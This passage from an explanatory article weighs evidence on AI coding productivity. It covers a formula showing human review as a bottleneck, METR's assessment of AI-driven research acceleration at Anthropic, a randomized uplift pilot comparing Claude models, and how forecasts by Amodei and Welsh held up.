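Here θ is how strongly output depends on what the previous step supplies, and σ is how easily a larger supply can replace human effort. The estimated σ is low, at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. With θ set to 0.5 for illustration, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, multiplying it by eight raises output by 25.9%, and even an unlimited amount would raise it by only 26.0%. At that point, only more or better reviewing would raise output further.

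The formula may make the bottleneck look a bit worse than it is. Part of the drop from 741% more lines to 109% more commits may come from agents writing longer code for the same job. People can also shift their effort, as in the example of the team, and companies can have agents do some of the review, which may leave people with less to check.

### Faster research at Anthropic

If AI programming has large benefits anywhere, they should appear at a company that builds the models, uses them constantly and has few doubts about them. In spring 2026, a reported fourfold productivity gain among Anthropic's staff attracted attention. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues for caution in interpreting this figure. Taken literally, it would mean that AI is as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings,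 which the post considers very unlikely. An engineer who spends 40% of the week coding and becomes four times as fast at that alone can do the same week's work in 70% of the time, a productivity gain of 43%.

METR examined Anthropic more closely than any other outside group. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees from August to October 2026. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. On benchmarks, the company had made about as much progress in the past year as in the two years before that. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and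 thought AI itself was the main cause.

The size of the effect is quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) puts the acceleration at 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and says it falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

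Anthropic's own August report gave a more cautious estimate. According to Benzinga, it described research as significantly faster with AI, but not yet twice as fast as without it. Chan and Huamani write that METR thought the public report understated the acceleration. The August estimate compares research with and without AI, while the other compares the present pace with an earlier one, so the two do not directly contradict each other.

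As on GitHub, the amount of code at Anthropic has grown much faster than the results. Engineers merged eight times as much code as in 2024, while the models were improving about twice as fast as before. The comparison is rough, because the two figures use different starting points and progress also depends on ideas and computing power.

A doubled pace is still far more than Chen and Stratton's companies gained. The difference may be that software can score much of the work of improving a model, so fewer results need a person's judgment. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but warned that the speedup might apply only to tasks that software or a language model can grade. It also cautioned that AI could not yet, without people, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

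*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), another METR study, avoids the problem of developers choosing their tasks by giving every participant the same one, which was to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Participants had eight hours of active working time, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

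All participants could use AI, which should make it easier to recruit people who depend on it. But this means the experiment measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one, not the benefit of AI as a whole. It was a pilot with a single task on which progress is easy to measure. A model that is much better at speeding up a script may offer less of an advantage when an engineer has to find out what a customer wants.

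### Which promises were kept?

Amodei's forecast was wrong by more than a few weeks for software as a whole. For Anthropic it was roughly right, though it may have come true somewhat late. The forecast was also little guide to how much programmers would accomplish, because 90% of the code can be a much smaller part of the work. Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing "essentially all" code by March 2026, and the published figures don't show whether Anthropic reached that level.

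AI probably now makes many programmers faster, as promised, though in early 2025 this was doubtful for experienced developers. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the average gain with the models of late 2026. Managers have reason to doubt anyone who claims to work ten times as fast, or who cites the 19% slowdown as if it described current tools.

Companies have not generally turned the extra code into a similar increase in finished software. Managers may have expected too much from tools that speed up one part of the job. But the studies mostly cover the first years of agents, and companies may need time to reorganize how they review code. Programmers' jobs have not disappeared. Chen and Stratton found no significant effect of agents on employment up to March 2026. Their data rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in companies' total staff, but not a fall of up to 13.8% among engineers.

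Welsh was right that AI would take over much of programming. His bolder forecast, that trained models would replace most programs, has not come true so far. People now use models directly for some jobs that once needed a program, but a model asked to analyze a large spreadsheet will often write and run a short program. The best-known achievements of coding agents are also conventional programs, such as the half-million lines of Bun that agents translated into Rust. AI has made such programs much cheaper to write, so people have produced more of them.
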